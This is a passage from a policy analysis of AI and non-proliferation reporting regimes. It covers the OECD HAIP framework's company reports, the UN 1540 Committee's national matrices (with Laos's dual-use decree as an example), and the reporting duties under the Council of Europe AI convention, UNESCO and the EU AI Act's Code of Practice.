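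There is better evidence that reporting helps the companies themselves. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. They also used it to compare themselves with their peers. These participants had just spent weeks on the exercise and may have wanted to justify it, but they were in a good position to know whether communication among their colleagues had improved.

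### How much detail did the reports contain?

Bogen and colleagues asked whether an outsider could use the reports, a harder question than the OECD had asked. Their reading of the 24 reports then available is the strongest part of the study, because anyone can repeat it. The 110 survey responses are weaker evidence, because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail, and the proportion would presumably be lower among most AI engineers and the general public.

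Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports, and all three donate to Brookings. By the time the study appeared, one of its authors had left to work for Amazon Web Services. But the study criticizes how large developers answered, so a bias in their favour is less likely to explain its main findings.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, according to an appendix by Bogen and colleagues, and half were 17 pages or shorter. Microsoft's was the longest, at 60 pages. The second longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. OpenAI's report had 30 pages, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10.

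The reports' different subjects were the more serious obstacle to comparison. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Eight wrote as developers, six wrote as deployers, and the other ten combined the two or took another approach. If one company writes that it tests "our systems" before release and another describes five tests on one named model, the second answer is more informative, but the second company does not necessarily test more. The first may run the same five tests on everything it makes.

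About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages. Some companies used links to add detail to an answer, while others gave only a link. Larger firms linked more because they already had policies and system cards to link to, while smaller organisations tended to write out what they did. Bogen and colleagues therefore concluded that the companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave the least detailed answers, despite having the most staff available to answer. The information may well exist on a company's own site, but it isn't organised there around the common set of questions that was the reason for having a framework.

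The gaps in the reports also varied by type of company. Telecommunications and IT services firms methodically described their ethics committees, legal review and security procedures, many of which predated their use of AI, but wrote little about the particular risks of advanced models. Small developers often described their testing in detail but said little about governance. Some small firms used the report partly as advertising. A careful reader could allow for these differences, but they would go uncorrected in an automated count of topics.

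Two further weaknesses matter more to anyone using the reports as evidence. First, companies described their red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave numbers such as error rates or test scores, so a reader could learn that a company had looked for dangerous behaviour but not whether it had found any. Second, most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out.

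A sentence such as "we conduct reviews before deployment" could describe a rule that has applied to every product for three years, or a procedure that a committee approved last month and nobody has used yet. The sentence does not specify which products the reviews cover or when they began. In either case, the company could honestly sign the version 1 declaration that its answers were accurate, and a later failure would not show that it had lied.

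Bogen and colleagues blame the questions as well as the companies for the vague answers. Many questions in effect covered only whether an organisation did something, not how. Companies replied that they had policies on privacy, but said little about whether they removed personal details from training data or prevented one user's information from reaching another. Their answers on responsibility and risk mitigation were even less specific.

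### What the 2026 reports say about AI agents

The 31 reports published on 2 October 2026 are the first whose answers analysts can count consistently, because of the tick boxes. Sixteen came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, and 15 came from new ones, nine of them French.

The first detailed results concern AI agents. They appear in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, which two of the three authors of the November analysis published on 1 December 2026. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have a handful that help with internal research, and others have added agent features to thousands of product releases. Among those 26:

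- 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents;
- 16 (62%) describe how they deal with agents in managing risk over a system's life cycle;
- 8 (31%) describe assessing the whole system in which an agent works, as well as the model.

An agent's risks depend heavily on what it is connected to. A model that misreads an invoice wastes somebody's time if it can only write a summary, but could lose a company a lot of money if it can also make payments. Testing the model alone would give the same result in both cases. The eight organisations that assess the whole system look at the agent's tools, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work people use it for. One of them, a business with fewer than ten employees, examines every AI tool for "what it could do without human action".

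The other 18 may carry out such an assessment without describing it, because the OECD counted only organisations that "describe" one. The OECD has also not checked whether the 20 that report ways of identifying agent risks actually use them.

The figures also give each organisation equal weight. A nine-person consultancy and Microsoft each count as one of the 26, although a weakness in Microsoft's controls could affect millions of people. All 31 organisations volunteered, and companies that have thought about agents are probably more willing to answer questions about them, so 77% is more likely to be an overestimate for the industry than an underestimate.

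Even with these limits, the counts are more useful than anything in the 2025 paper, because they show a practice that a minority of reporters describe and that the others could copy. If the OECD asks the same question next year, readers will be able to see whether more than eight organisations describe the practice, and whether any organisation has stopped reporting a practice it once claimed.

### Did version 2.0 answer the criticisms?

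Version 2.0 mostly addressed the difficulty of comparing reports. It includes three things that Bogen and colleagues had asked for: a mixture of structured and open questions, guidance suited to a company's role, and more detail on who makes decisions about risky systems. Its tick boxes should also reduce the problem of companies giving links instead of answers.

The OECD has done less to help readers use the results. Bogen and colleagues wanted readers to be able to filter reports by type of organisation, size of company and topic. The OECD's site lets readers search by keyword, country and reporting period. A hospital that wanted to compare the incident procedures of several model developers would still have to open each report. This would be easy to fix, since companies already declare their roles on the form.

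Evidence of effectiveness has improved little, since companies still need not give test results. By ticking a box, a company at least claims to do something now, which is an improvement on prose that could describe future plans. Bogen and colleagues also wanted readers to know which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who the auditor was and what it had found, but readers still mostly cannot tell which claims have been audited.

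Saeri and colleagues, who are mainly at MIT, raise a different objection. They agree that version 2.0 is better than version 1, but point out that it has no questions about which AI risks an organisation faces or which safeguards address each risk. A company could describe its whole risk management process on the form without naming any risk that the process is meant to manage.

The same safeguard can be adequate for one use and useless for another. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital and a shop that use the same image-recognition model. The hospital uses it to look for skin cancer, and the main danger is that it works less well on darker skin. The shop uses it to process returned goods, and the danger is that fraudsters learn to fool it. If both report only that they tested the model before deployment, a reader can't tell whether either tested for the relevant danger.

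Their study of public documents suggests what companies disclose without being asked. Of the world's 100 largest listed companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely connected a measure to a particular risk, and 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination (85%) far more often than misalignment (15%), in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed when the researchers drew it up in December 2025. The researchers also collected most of the documents before version 2.0 existed, so the results show the reporting habits that the new form would need to change, but not whether it has changed them.

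The objection slightly overstates the problem with version 2.0. Saeri and colleagues themselves note that many of its options refer to particular areas of risk, and that one question invites companies to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. A conscientious company will therefore name some risks. But the form allows a less conscientious company to avoid naming any, and readers most need to be able to distinguish that company's report from the others.

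Companies might object that listing their risks beside their safeguards would help attackers. Saeri and colleagues respond that a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences, and that listed companies in the United States already have to describe publicly how they manage cybersecurity risks. This seems right for most risks. A developer would reveal little of use to attackers by stating that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, that it screens requests for this reason, and that an outside group has tested the screening. It could keep private how the screening works and how the testers got past it.

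A second change would make the tick boxes more informative. An empty box can mean that a company does not follow a practice, that the practice is irrelevant to its business, or that the person filling in the form overlooked it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, deals with this by requiring an organisation to list every control and justify in writing why it included or omitted each one. The OECD could ask for one sentence beside each empty box, at least from model developers. That would lengthen a form the OECD has just tried to shorten, and small companies would have good reason to complain. The request would be more reasonable for Google or OpenAI, which have reported twice and have the staff to answer.

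## What do states report to the 1540 Committee, and how complete is the record?

States reporting on resolution 1540 have more freedom than companies reporting to the OECD, because they can describe their laws in any form they like. The 1540 Committee's experts then enter the information in each state's matrix. By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN member states had reported at least once, but very few had sent anything recently, so a matrix can be years out of date.

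### From a national report to a matrix

The Security Council asked states to submit their first reports by 28 October 2004. The reports were to cover the resolution's main obligations and, where appropriate, related subjects such as cooperation against smuggling. The UN 1540 Committee accepts a narrative, a completed matrix template or a mix of the two. Laos submitted a matrix in 2020 and a five-page narrative in 2025.

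States do not have to report again after their first report. The Council only encourages them to send additional information "when appropriate" or when the committee asks for it, so a government cannot be late with a second report the way a company could under version 1 of the OECD's framework.

The committee's Group of Experts prepares a matrix for every member state, including those that have never reported. The experts start with national reports and add other official information, including what governments have given to other intergovernmental organisations. They review the matrices periodically, and the committee shares each updated draft with the state, which can comment and send more material. Once the state agrees to the contents, the committee approves the matrix and, if the state consents, publishes it on its website.

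A government therefore influences its own matrix by supplying most of the information, commenting on the draft and deciding whether to allow publication. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, because officials usually know their own laws better than a few experts in New York do. It also makes a published matrix poor evidence of anything the government would rather hide. An expert who suspected that border guards were ignoring a law could record that suspicion in a published matrix only if the government agreed.

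The committee then refers to the matrix when it talks with the state and arranges technical assistance. If the fields on export licensing are empty, for instance, the experts can ask whether the government wants help drafting a law, and the committee can suggest who might provide it. In November 2025, 46 states and 20 international or regional organisations were offering assistance, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The committee had received five new requests for help that year. Its experts had also visited four states in the past year to work on voluntary national action plans, in which governments set out what they intend to do next.

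The UN 1540 Committee states that the matrices do not measure compliance and do not prejudice any discussion elsewhere of whether a state is meeting its obligations. Neither a full matrix nor one with empty fields is therefore an official finding on a state's compliance.

### What the matrix contains

The matrix follows the structure of the resolution. It opens with treaties and organisations that the state has joined, and its main parts then record national measures:

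| Part | What the rows cover |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using a weapon; helping with or financing these activities |
| Accounting and security | Keeping account of materials, securing them and physically protecting them |
| Border and export controls | Border checks, brokering, export laws, licensing, control lists, end users and goods in transit |

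The template separates nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it separates the legal framework from enforcement, with space to cite the source of each measure. One activity can therefore produce six entries. For example, the experts record whether the law forbids making each of the three kinds of weapon and whether the state can punish it.

The experts can fill in the enforcement entries by citing the penalties in a law, whether or not a court has ever imposed them, so readers can easily overestimate what the entries show. A country that has prosecuted several smugglers could have the same entry as one that has never opened an investigation.

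In many fields the experts use one of three marks or leave the field blank:

- "X" means that the committee considers that the state has taken a required step, or that the state has cited a specific law or government practice as evidence of one.
- "?" means that the references are incomplete or may not be directly relevant.
- "NA" means that the field does not apply, because the state has specified through a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities.
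- A blank means that the committee does not have enough information to enter an "X" or a "?".

An "X" therefore needs only a relevant citation. A state could receive an "X" in the same field for a law that covers three dangerous chemicals or one that covers three hundred, and a reader would have to look up the law to know which.

### Following a Lao decree into the matrix

Laos, for example, recently reported a law that its previous matrix could not have included. The Lao People's Democratic Republic's *Note verbale dated 3 June 2025 from the Permanent Mission* (2025) contains the country's third report. Under chemical controls, it lists a 2016 law on chemicals and several newer measures, including a government decree of 20 November 2023 on "dual-use goods", which are products and technologies with civilian uses that could also help someone make a weapon.

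The report gives only the decree's title and date, which do not tell the experts which fields to fill. For that they need the text, which Laos's official trade website publishes in English. The Government of Lao PDR's *Decree on the Management of Dual-Use Goods* (2023) would provide entries for at least six fields:

| Provision of the decree | Matrix field |
|---|---|
| Articles 8 and 9: a list of dual-use goods in ten categories, which the trade ministry revises | Control lists |
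| Article 10: a licence for exports and transit | Licensing and transit |
| Article 10: the same procedure for unlisted goods that an exporter knows or suspects may be used for a weapon | "Catch-all" controls |
| Article 11: a certificate identifying the end user and purpose | End-user controls |
| Article 17: a certificate for brokers who arrange sales between other countries | Brokering |
| Articles 14 and 35: power to revoke licences and seize goods | Enforcement |

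Even with the decree's text, the experts have to make some judgements. Laos lists the decree under chemical and nuclear controls but not under biological ones. Yet the decree defines weapons of mass destruction to include biological weapons, so its catch-all rule covers unlisted laboratory equipment that an exporter suspects someone will use to make them. An expert who relied on the report's headings could leave the biological fields blank even though the decree applies to them.

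An "X" for licensing could also make Laos's controls look more complete than they are. Article 12 leaves the detailed procedure and timetable for issuing licences to a separate regulation. In its 2025 report, Laos said that it was still drafting a ministerial decision on the export and transit of dual-use goods. If that decision is the missing regulation, the experts could correctly enter an "X" while exporters still had no complete procedure to follow.

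Laos is more open in its report about biological risks. It told the committee that some of its laws needed further revision to cover the subject fully and meet its treaty obligations. Many of the biological measures it lists are laboratory manuals, guidelines and strategies. These may help keep a pathogen secure, but a laboratory manual would be weak support for an entry saying that Laos bans acquiring biological weapons. The experts can mark references of this kind with a "?".

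Laos had a reason to be frank, because it ended its report by asking for help drafting laws on export controls and on chemical and biological weapons. A government that did not want help filling a gap would have less reason to disclose it.

A new law can take more than two years to appear in a state's matrix. Laos signed the decree in November 2023 and sent its report about 18 months later. The committee posted the report on 2 July 2025 and planned to start updating the matrices in 2026. In the meantime, anyone relying on Laos's 2020 matrix would have missed the decree.

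An earlier Lao matrix, which the 1540 Committee (2010) approved on 24 November 2010, dates the country's report to 3 May 2005, more than five years before. A matrix's approval date is therefore a poor guide to the age of its information, although the experts may have added newer material from other official sources.

Laos may report more promptly in future, because Article 36 of the decree makes the foreign ministry responsible for reporting to the UN on dual-use goods under resolution 1540. This is a firmer instruction than the Security Council's, which only encourages states to send such updates.

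### What an empty field can mean

A blank field in a country's matrix means only that the committee lacks information. If the field for brokering is blank, the country might have no law on brokers. It might have a law but not have told the committee, as with Laos and its decree for a year and a half. Or it might have published the law somewhere the experts did not search.

How to fill a gap in the record depends on its cause. A country without a law may need help drafting one, which can take years. A country that has not reported its law only needs to send an email, and a law that nobody has found requires only a better search. A donor that treated every blank as a missing law could send lawyers to draft one for a country that only needed its existing law translated.

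Comparisons between countries have the same problem. A government that publishes its laws online in a widely read language makes the experts' work easier and will probably have fewer blanks than an equally strict government that does not. The eight states that have never reported are the extreme case. The experts have only other official sources for them, so their blanks reflect the missing report more than a lack of laws.

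The matrix can also overstate a state's controls. If a parliament repeals a law, or a ministry closes the office that enforced it, the "X" remains until the experts next revise the entry. Governments have less reason to report such changes than to report a new law, so old entries are more likely to overstate controls than to understate them.

The committee could reduce the ambiguity by adding a mark for "the state confirms that it has no such measure". Officials already see the draft matrix and could confirm gaps then, so outsiders would know which blanks meant that a measure was missing. But a confirmed gap would look much like a finding that the state was in breach, and several governments do not want the committee to make such findings. A state could also refuse to let the committee publish a matrix with the mark. Ambiguous blanks make the matrix less informative, but they probably make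 governments more willing to agree to it.

### Where AI fits

The current template, from 2017, has no field for AI. States choose what to include in their national reports, however, so a state could still report a law against using AI to help weapon-makers. The experts could then cite the law beside an existing entry, such as one in the rows on helping someone make a weapon or on controlling technology.

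However, the citation would be hard to find. An "X" for assistance shows that the state has some relevant prohibition, which may come from an old criminal code. In that case, a new law on AI would add a line of text but leave the mark unchanged. Researchers couldn't count the marks to learn how many states had passed such laws, or look for blank fields to find states that had never considered the subject. They would have to search the citations in every matrix, and they would still miss any law that a government had not reported.

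There is little sign of AI in the recent reports or in the committee's own statements. Laos does not mention it in its 2025 report, the only national report the committee posted that year according to its *What's New?* page, a log of changes to its website. The chair did not mention AI in three statements about the committee's work in August, October and November 2025, and the committee's short summaries of its 2024 and 2025 meetings do not mention it either. An older report could conceivably do so, but states had sent nearly all their reports before governments began to worry about chatbots helping people make weapons.

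UN staff who support the committee have paid more attention to AI. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that officials and companies discussed AI as a challenge for export controls at a forum in Manila in March 2026. Participants in a symposium at the University of Warwick in June considered how AI was changing proliferation risks. The office is also seeking partners and money for an AI tool that would help national authorities identify controlled goods. This staff work does not commit the committee's 15 member governments to ask states about AI.

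The committee's members discussed its template in June and July 2025, and the experts gave a presentation on it in November. The summaries do not record what anyone proposed or any decision to change the template. In August, South Korea had raised the effect of new technology on the template, but the discussions may have been about something else, such as removing overlapping fields.

A new field for AI would be easy to draft but would probably be blank for most states at first, and those blanks would have the same three possible meanings as any others. The committee would learn more if it also asked states directly about AI, because a reply of "no" would be clear. Either step would be difficult because Russia objects to bringing digital subjects into the committee's work, and the committee's usual procedure lets any one member block a proposal.

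### 185 first reports and very few updates

The committee's main statistic is the number of states that have submitted a first report. Mozambique's report brought the total to 185, according to a United Nations account of a 2022 Council briefing, and it was still 185 in March 2026. Eight states have never reported. The committee wrote to them in June 2024 and September 2025, and its chair met several of them during 2024, but none had sent a report by March 2026.

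The other figures show how states have taken part since their first report. Most come from the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (6 August 2025).

| Measure | Number | Divisor | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that had filed a first report, March 2026 | 185 | 193 member states | 96% |
| States that had named a point of contact, March 2026 | 157 | 193 member states | 81% |
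| States that had ever sent a voluntary action plan, August 2025 | 39 | 193 member states | 20% |
| States that sent additional information, late March 2024 to early August 2025 | 2 | 185 earlier reporters | 1% |

By August 2025 states had sent 539 reports. Of these, 185 were first reports and 354 were later ones, an average of about two later reports per reporting state. The average does not show how the later reports are spread among states. Some may have sent five or six while others stopped after their first.

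States sent the 354 later reports unevenly over about 21 years, at an average of roughly 17 a year. At that rate, the committee would have received more than 20 in the 16 months that the chair's briefing covered. It received two, one of them presumably from Laos.

Timing may explain part of this decline. Governments have more reason to write when the experts are revising the matrices, which is when Laos wrote in May 2020, and the 16 months fell between two revisions. A count that began in 2026 might be much higher. Even so, a system that depends on revisions every six years or so will have long periods in which almost no government reports a new law.

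The 96% rate conceals this because the committee permanently counts a state as a reporter once it has filed a first report. If all 185 states stopped reporting tomorrow, the rate would still be 96% in 2040. Liberia last submitted a report in 2013, according to UNODA, but it counts the same as Laos.

A first report can also contain very little. A state that only sent a letter in 2004 promising a law counts among the 185, even if its parliament never passed the law.

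The age of each state's latest report would be a more useful statistic. The committee could use the dates on documents it already holds to publish the median age, or the share of states that have reported in the past five years. The UN has no equivalent of the return rate for the OECD's framework, partly because the Council never set a date for a second report.

Governments still show some interest in the committee. In 2025, 20 states updated the contact details of the officials responsible for the resolution. At a two-day open meeting that October, 42 states made statements, according to Security Council Report. Many more governments spoke about the resolution than sent a written account of their laws. A speech can focus on successes and takes less work than a report, which may require several ministries to check what their rules say.

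The committee also receives some new information outside national reports. During 2025 it posted requests for assistance from Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala, an action plan from Ecuador, and the results of an exercise in which the Philippines and Singapore reviewed each other's export controls. The experts can learn from these documents about laws that no national report mentions, and in the export control review, another government had examined each country's system. But the documents cover only what each state chose to work on, so they cannot replace regular reports on the whole resolution.

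### Measuring change between reviews

Every few years the committee uses the matrices to assess how far states as a group have carried out the resolution. It completed comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and shorter ones in 2006, 2008 and 2011, according to its *Open Briefing for Member States and International, Regional and Subregional Organizations* (2025). In November 2025 the chair told the Council that the 2022 review had identified "significant progress".

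Comparing the number of fields marked "X" in successive reviews is an imperfect measure of progress, because the total can rise without states passing new laws. Suppose a country banned the possession of chemical weapons in 1998 but first told the committee about the ban in 2020. Its matrix would gain an "X" between the 2016 and 2022 reviews, although nothing in the country had changed. The addition would give the committee useful information about an old law, but a reader could mistake it for a new one.

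Changes to the template make the totals harder to compare. The committee approved revised versions in 2013 and 2017, partly to reduce the number of fields. The first revision came partway through the period covered by the 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), which ran from April 2011 to April 2016. The second came partway through the next review period, which ended in April 2021.

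If the experts merge two fields that both contain an "X", the total falls by one even though the law has not changed. The percentage of fields completed partly avoids this problem, but it can rise just because the committee removed fields that states rarely filled. A fair comparison would use only fields that appear in both versions of the template, or apply the new one to the old information.

Much of the evidence in the 2022 review was also about two years old by the time the committee finished. The experts were revising all the matrices in July 2020 and consulting states about them that October. The committee discussed their analysis of the results in June 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted its schedule, and held public consultations a year later.

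Laws change slowly enough that a two-year delay is tolerable for most of the resolution. The delay would be a more serious weakness in a review of AI, because the models in use could change several times between when a state reported a safeguard and when the committee published its findings.

### The 2026 update and the 2027 review

The committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027. It adopted a paper on how to conduct the review in December 2025, and work on the matrices had begun by March 2026, according to that month's briefing to the Council. The committee invited states to send updated information by the end of May 2026. The invitation gives governments a common date and a reason to write, which the resolution itself no longer does, but they are not required to respond.

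A few governments showed signs of responding. The United Kingdom's expert at the UN said the country intended to update its whole matrix, with several ministries taking part. UN staff discussed replacing Liberia's 2013 report at a workshop there in late April and gave officials templates and guidance. Liberia, which has not reported in 13 years, then had only about a month before the deadline.

In March 2026 the Group of Experts had only six of its nine members, and the committee was still considering how to fill the three vacancies. If the 193 matrices were divided equally, each of the six would have about 32 to revise, compared with 21 in a full group. The group's coordinator, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil, had started only that January. The United Kingdom's expert said the committee's plan for the year allowed extra time for translation because of UN staff cuts.

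The vacancies are most likely to affect the states that need the experts most. A government with a large legal staff can complete the template itself and leave the experts to check the citations. If a government sends nothing, the experts have to find and interpret its laws without help. With fewer experts, more laws will probably go unnoticed, and their fields in the template will stay blank.

Members of the committee also disagree about how freely the experts should work. Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly, while the United States favours less oversight. In November 2025 the United States complained that the experts had been unable to attend some regional meetings because one Council member objected. At such meetings the experts can explain to officials what a report should contain and hear about laws that those officials have not yet reported.

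The committee has also had trouble organising itself. It held no formal meeting between early December 2024 and mid-June 2025, and its chair for 2025 was not in place until 29 May. The United Kingdom's expert said that six revisions of that year's work programme had failed to win agreement. The 2026 programme was written to avoid contentious subjects and passed after a single draft. But governments had again not agreed on a chair by March, and in late April the Council's president for that month was still standing in.

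These delays could affect the 2027 review even if many states answered the request. The experts have to read the replies, revise the matrices and send them back to the states for comment before the committee can approve them. A government that reported a new law in May 2026 may wait many months to see it in its matrix, and any law it passes in the meantime will need another update.

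## What must be reported to the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the EU AI Office?

Three further reporting channels, unlike resolution 1540, have rules written for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has an AI treaty that obliges its parties to report, but the first reports are not due before 2029. UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, expects governments to report every four years on its non-binding AI recommendation. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives much more detailed reports from companies that develop the most capable models. The office can demand more information and test the models itself, but the public sees little of what the companies file.

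### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Under Article 24, each party must report within two years of becoming a party and "periodically thereafter". The report must describe how the party has applied the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them, and how it has dealt with risks from other private uses of AI.

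Most other details are still undecided. The Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, will choose the format and procedure for the reports. It must adopt its rules by consensus within 12 months of the convention's entry into force. The convention does not specify whether the reports will be public.

The convention will enter into force after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June. By 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states.

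If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 May 2027, and the first five parties would have to report by 1 May 2029. The Conference could take until May 2028 to adopt its rules, which would leave governments a year to write their reports. Switzerland has decided to ratify but is unlikely to bring these dates forward. Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the country's communications office, lists the public consultation on the necessary law for spring 2027.

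The reports will leave out some of the most dangerous uses of AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Article 16 requires parties to have measures for managing AI risks, including, "where appropriate", testing before first use.

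Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Anyone comparing these three parties' reports will therefore be comparing different commitments. No EU member state has signed separately, so a single EU report may have to describe practice in 27 countries.

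According to the Council of Europe's web page on the convention, the Conference determines how far parties are implementing it. The treaty's wording is more cautious, referring to "facilitating" implementation and identifying problems. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the Conference's recommendations on interpreting and applying the convention will not be legally binding. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported criticism that the treaty lacked enforcement mechanisms.

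A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, was more hopeful and expected the reporting obligation and peer pressure to "foster advances over time". Research by Creamer and Simmons on human rights treaties gives this some support, but independent experts review the reports under those treaties. Under the AI convention, governments will read each other's reports, and a government that criticises another can expect to be criticised in return.

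The Conference could reduce this problem by using Article 26, which requires every party to have an independent body that oversees compliance at home. If the Conference invited those bodies to comment on their governments' reports, it would have a second source from each country.

### UNESCO's four-yearly reports

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two years after asking UNESCO to prepare "an international standard-setting instrument" on the subject. The Recommendation covers areas such as ethical impact assessment, data policy and education. It does not bind governments, but Article VIII of UNESCO's constitution requires them to report on what they have done about the organisation's recommendations. Resolution 1540, by contrast, imposes binding duties on states but does not oblige them to report.

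States must report on their progress and practices every four years, according to Robotics & Automation News (2023). UNESCO's staff normally combine such national reports into a single document for its governing bodies. Four years is a long interval for AI. A government that reported in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would not owe another report until November 2026.

The same General Conference adopted the Recommendation on Open Science, and the response to it gives some idea of how many governments might report on AI. In its first reporting round, 77 countries had submitted reports by June 2025, according to UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025). That is about 40% of UNESCO's 194 member states at the time. The rate for AI could be higher, because governments pay it more attention, or lower, because responsibility for it is often split between ministries.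 The 40% is also not comparable with the 1540 Committee's 96%, which accumulated over two decades.

UNESCO also has a Readiness Assessment Methodology, which helps a government find gaps in its laws, institutions and skills. More than 40 countries were working with UNESCO on AI policy by April 2023, but this figure does not show how many had reported. Like the 1540 Committee's work on assistance, the assessment gives governments a reason to be open about what they lack.

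Companies can compare their practices with the Recommendation through the AI Company Data Initiative. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* reports that 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. A form with only a question about whether companies had a programme would have made training look more than twice as common as it was by the stricter measure. A national report could also make training look more common than it is if the government writes that it "provides training on AI ethics" without saying to whom.

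### What developers send to the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. It places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will.

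Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives few details of how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills them in. Its chapter on safety and security commits companies to sending the AI Office three kinds of document:

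| Document | What it contains | When the company sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | How the company identifies risks, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces them | Within five business days of approving it, and again after each update |
| Model report | The risks, test results and safeguards of a particular model, and the reasons for releasing it | By the time of release, with later updates |
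| Serious-incident report | What happened, the model's role and the company's response | Between two and 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |

Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, for example to someone's health. They then send further reports until the incident is over. The OECD's questionnaire has no equivalent requirement to report individual incidents.

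Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. Signing gives them an agreed way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The EU's rules therefore cover developers that the OECD's framework does not. Meta and xAI must comply with the Act if they offer a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, and so must a Chinese developer, even if it gives the model away. A company can choose not to take part in the OECD's framework, but it can avoid the EU's rules only by keeping its model off the EU market and losing customers there.

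Outsiders cannot calculate a submission rate for the EU as they can for the OECD, because companies send the documents to the Office rather than to a public website. Many developers publish their safety frameworks and accounts of their tests, but the published versions may differ from what the Office receives.

### Confidentiality and enforcement

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. Under this protection, companies that have signed the Code agree to give the Office unredacted frameworks and model reports, except where national security law requires redactions.

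The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Act separately requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, which is useful to copyright holders but contains little about whether a model is dangerous.

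The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. It relies on the AI Office to use them. The main powers are to:

- demand documents and information from a provider (Article 91);
- evaluate a model, if necessary with outside experts and access to its source code (Article 92);
- require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93);
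- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission can fine developers for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", among other things. That wording most clearly fits replies to a formal request under Article 91, so a company might argue that it does not cover a misleading sentence in a model report. The Office could respond by asking for the same information in a formal request.

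Article 92 matters most for the reports' value as evidence, because it lets the AI Office test a model and obtain results that the developer did not produce. The Office can therefore verify what developers report, which the OECD and the 1540 Committee do not do. But it can test only some models and some claims.

The rules also have a gap for older models, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring those they released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

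### Two ways of asking about risk before release

*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes a detailed comparison of the OECD and EU requirements by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the HAIP framework concern matters the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is about 46% of all the questions. The article's claim that companies can reuse evidence they prepared for the EU therefore seems right, but for over half of the questions they would need to do more than adapt an EU answer.

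Even where the subjects match, the answers can be very different. Both channels cover how a company assesses risk before it releases a model:

| | HAIP framework, version 2.0 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the answer | The organisation's practices; it need not name a model | A particular model |
| Decision to release | Who decides, on what evidence and with which safeguards | Why the company considers this model's risks acceptable |
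| Test results | Optional | Required, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs |
| Outside testers | Whether the company uses them | Their reports if available, or the reasons for not using any |
| What the reader can do next | Nothing under the framework | Demand more information, test the model or restrict its release |

Suppose a developer finds that its new model is much better than the last one at helping users work with dangerous viruses. The developer could truthfully write in its OECD report that a safety committee reviews the test results and must approve every release. It could have written the same sentence about the previous model, so readers would learn nothing about the new danger.

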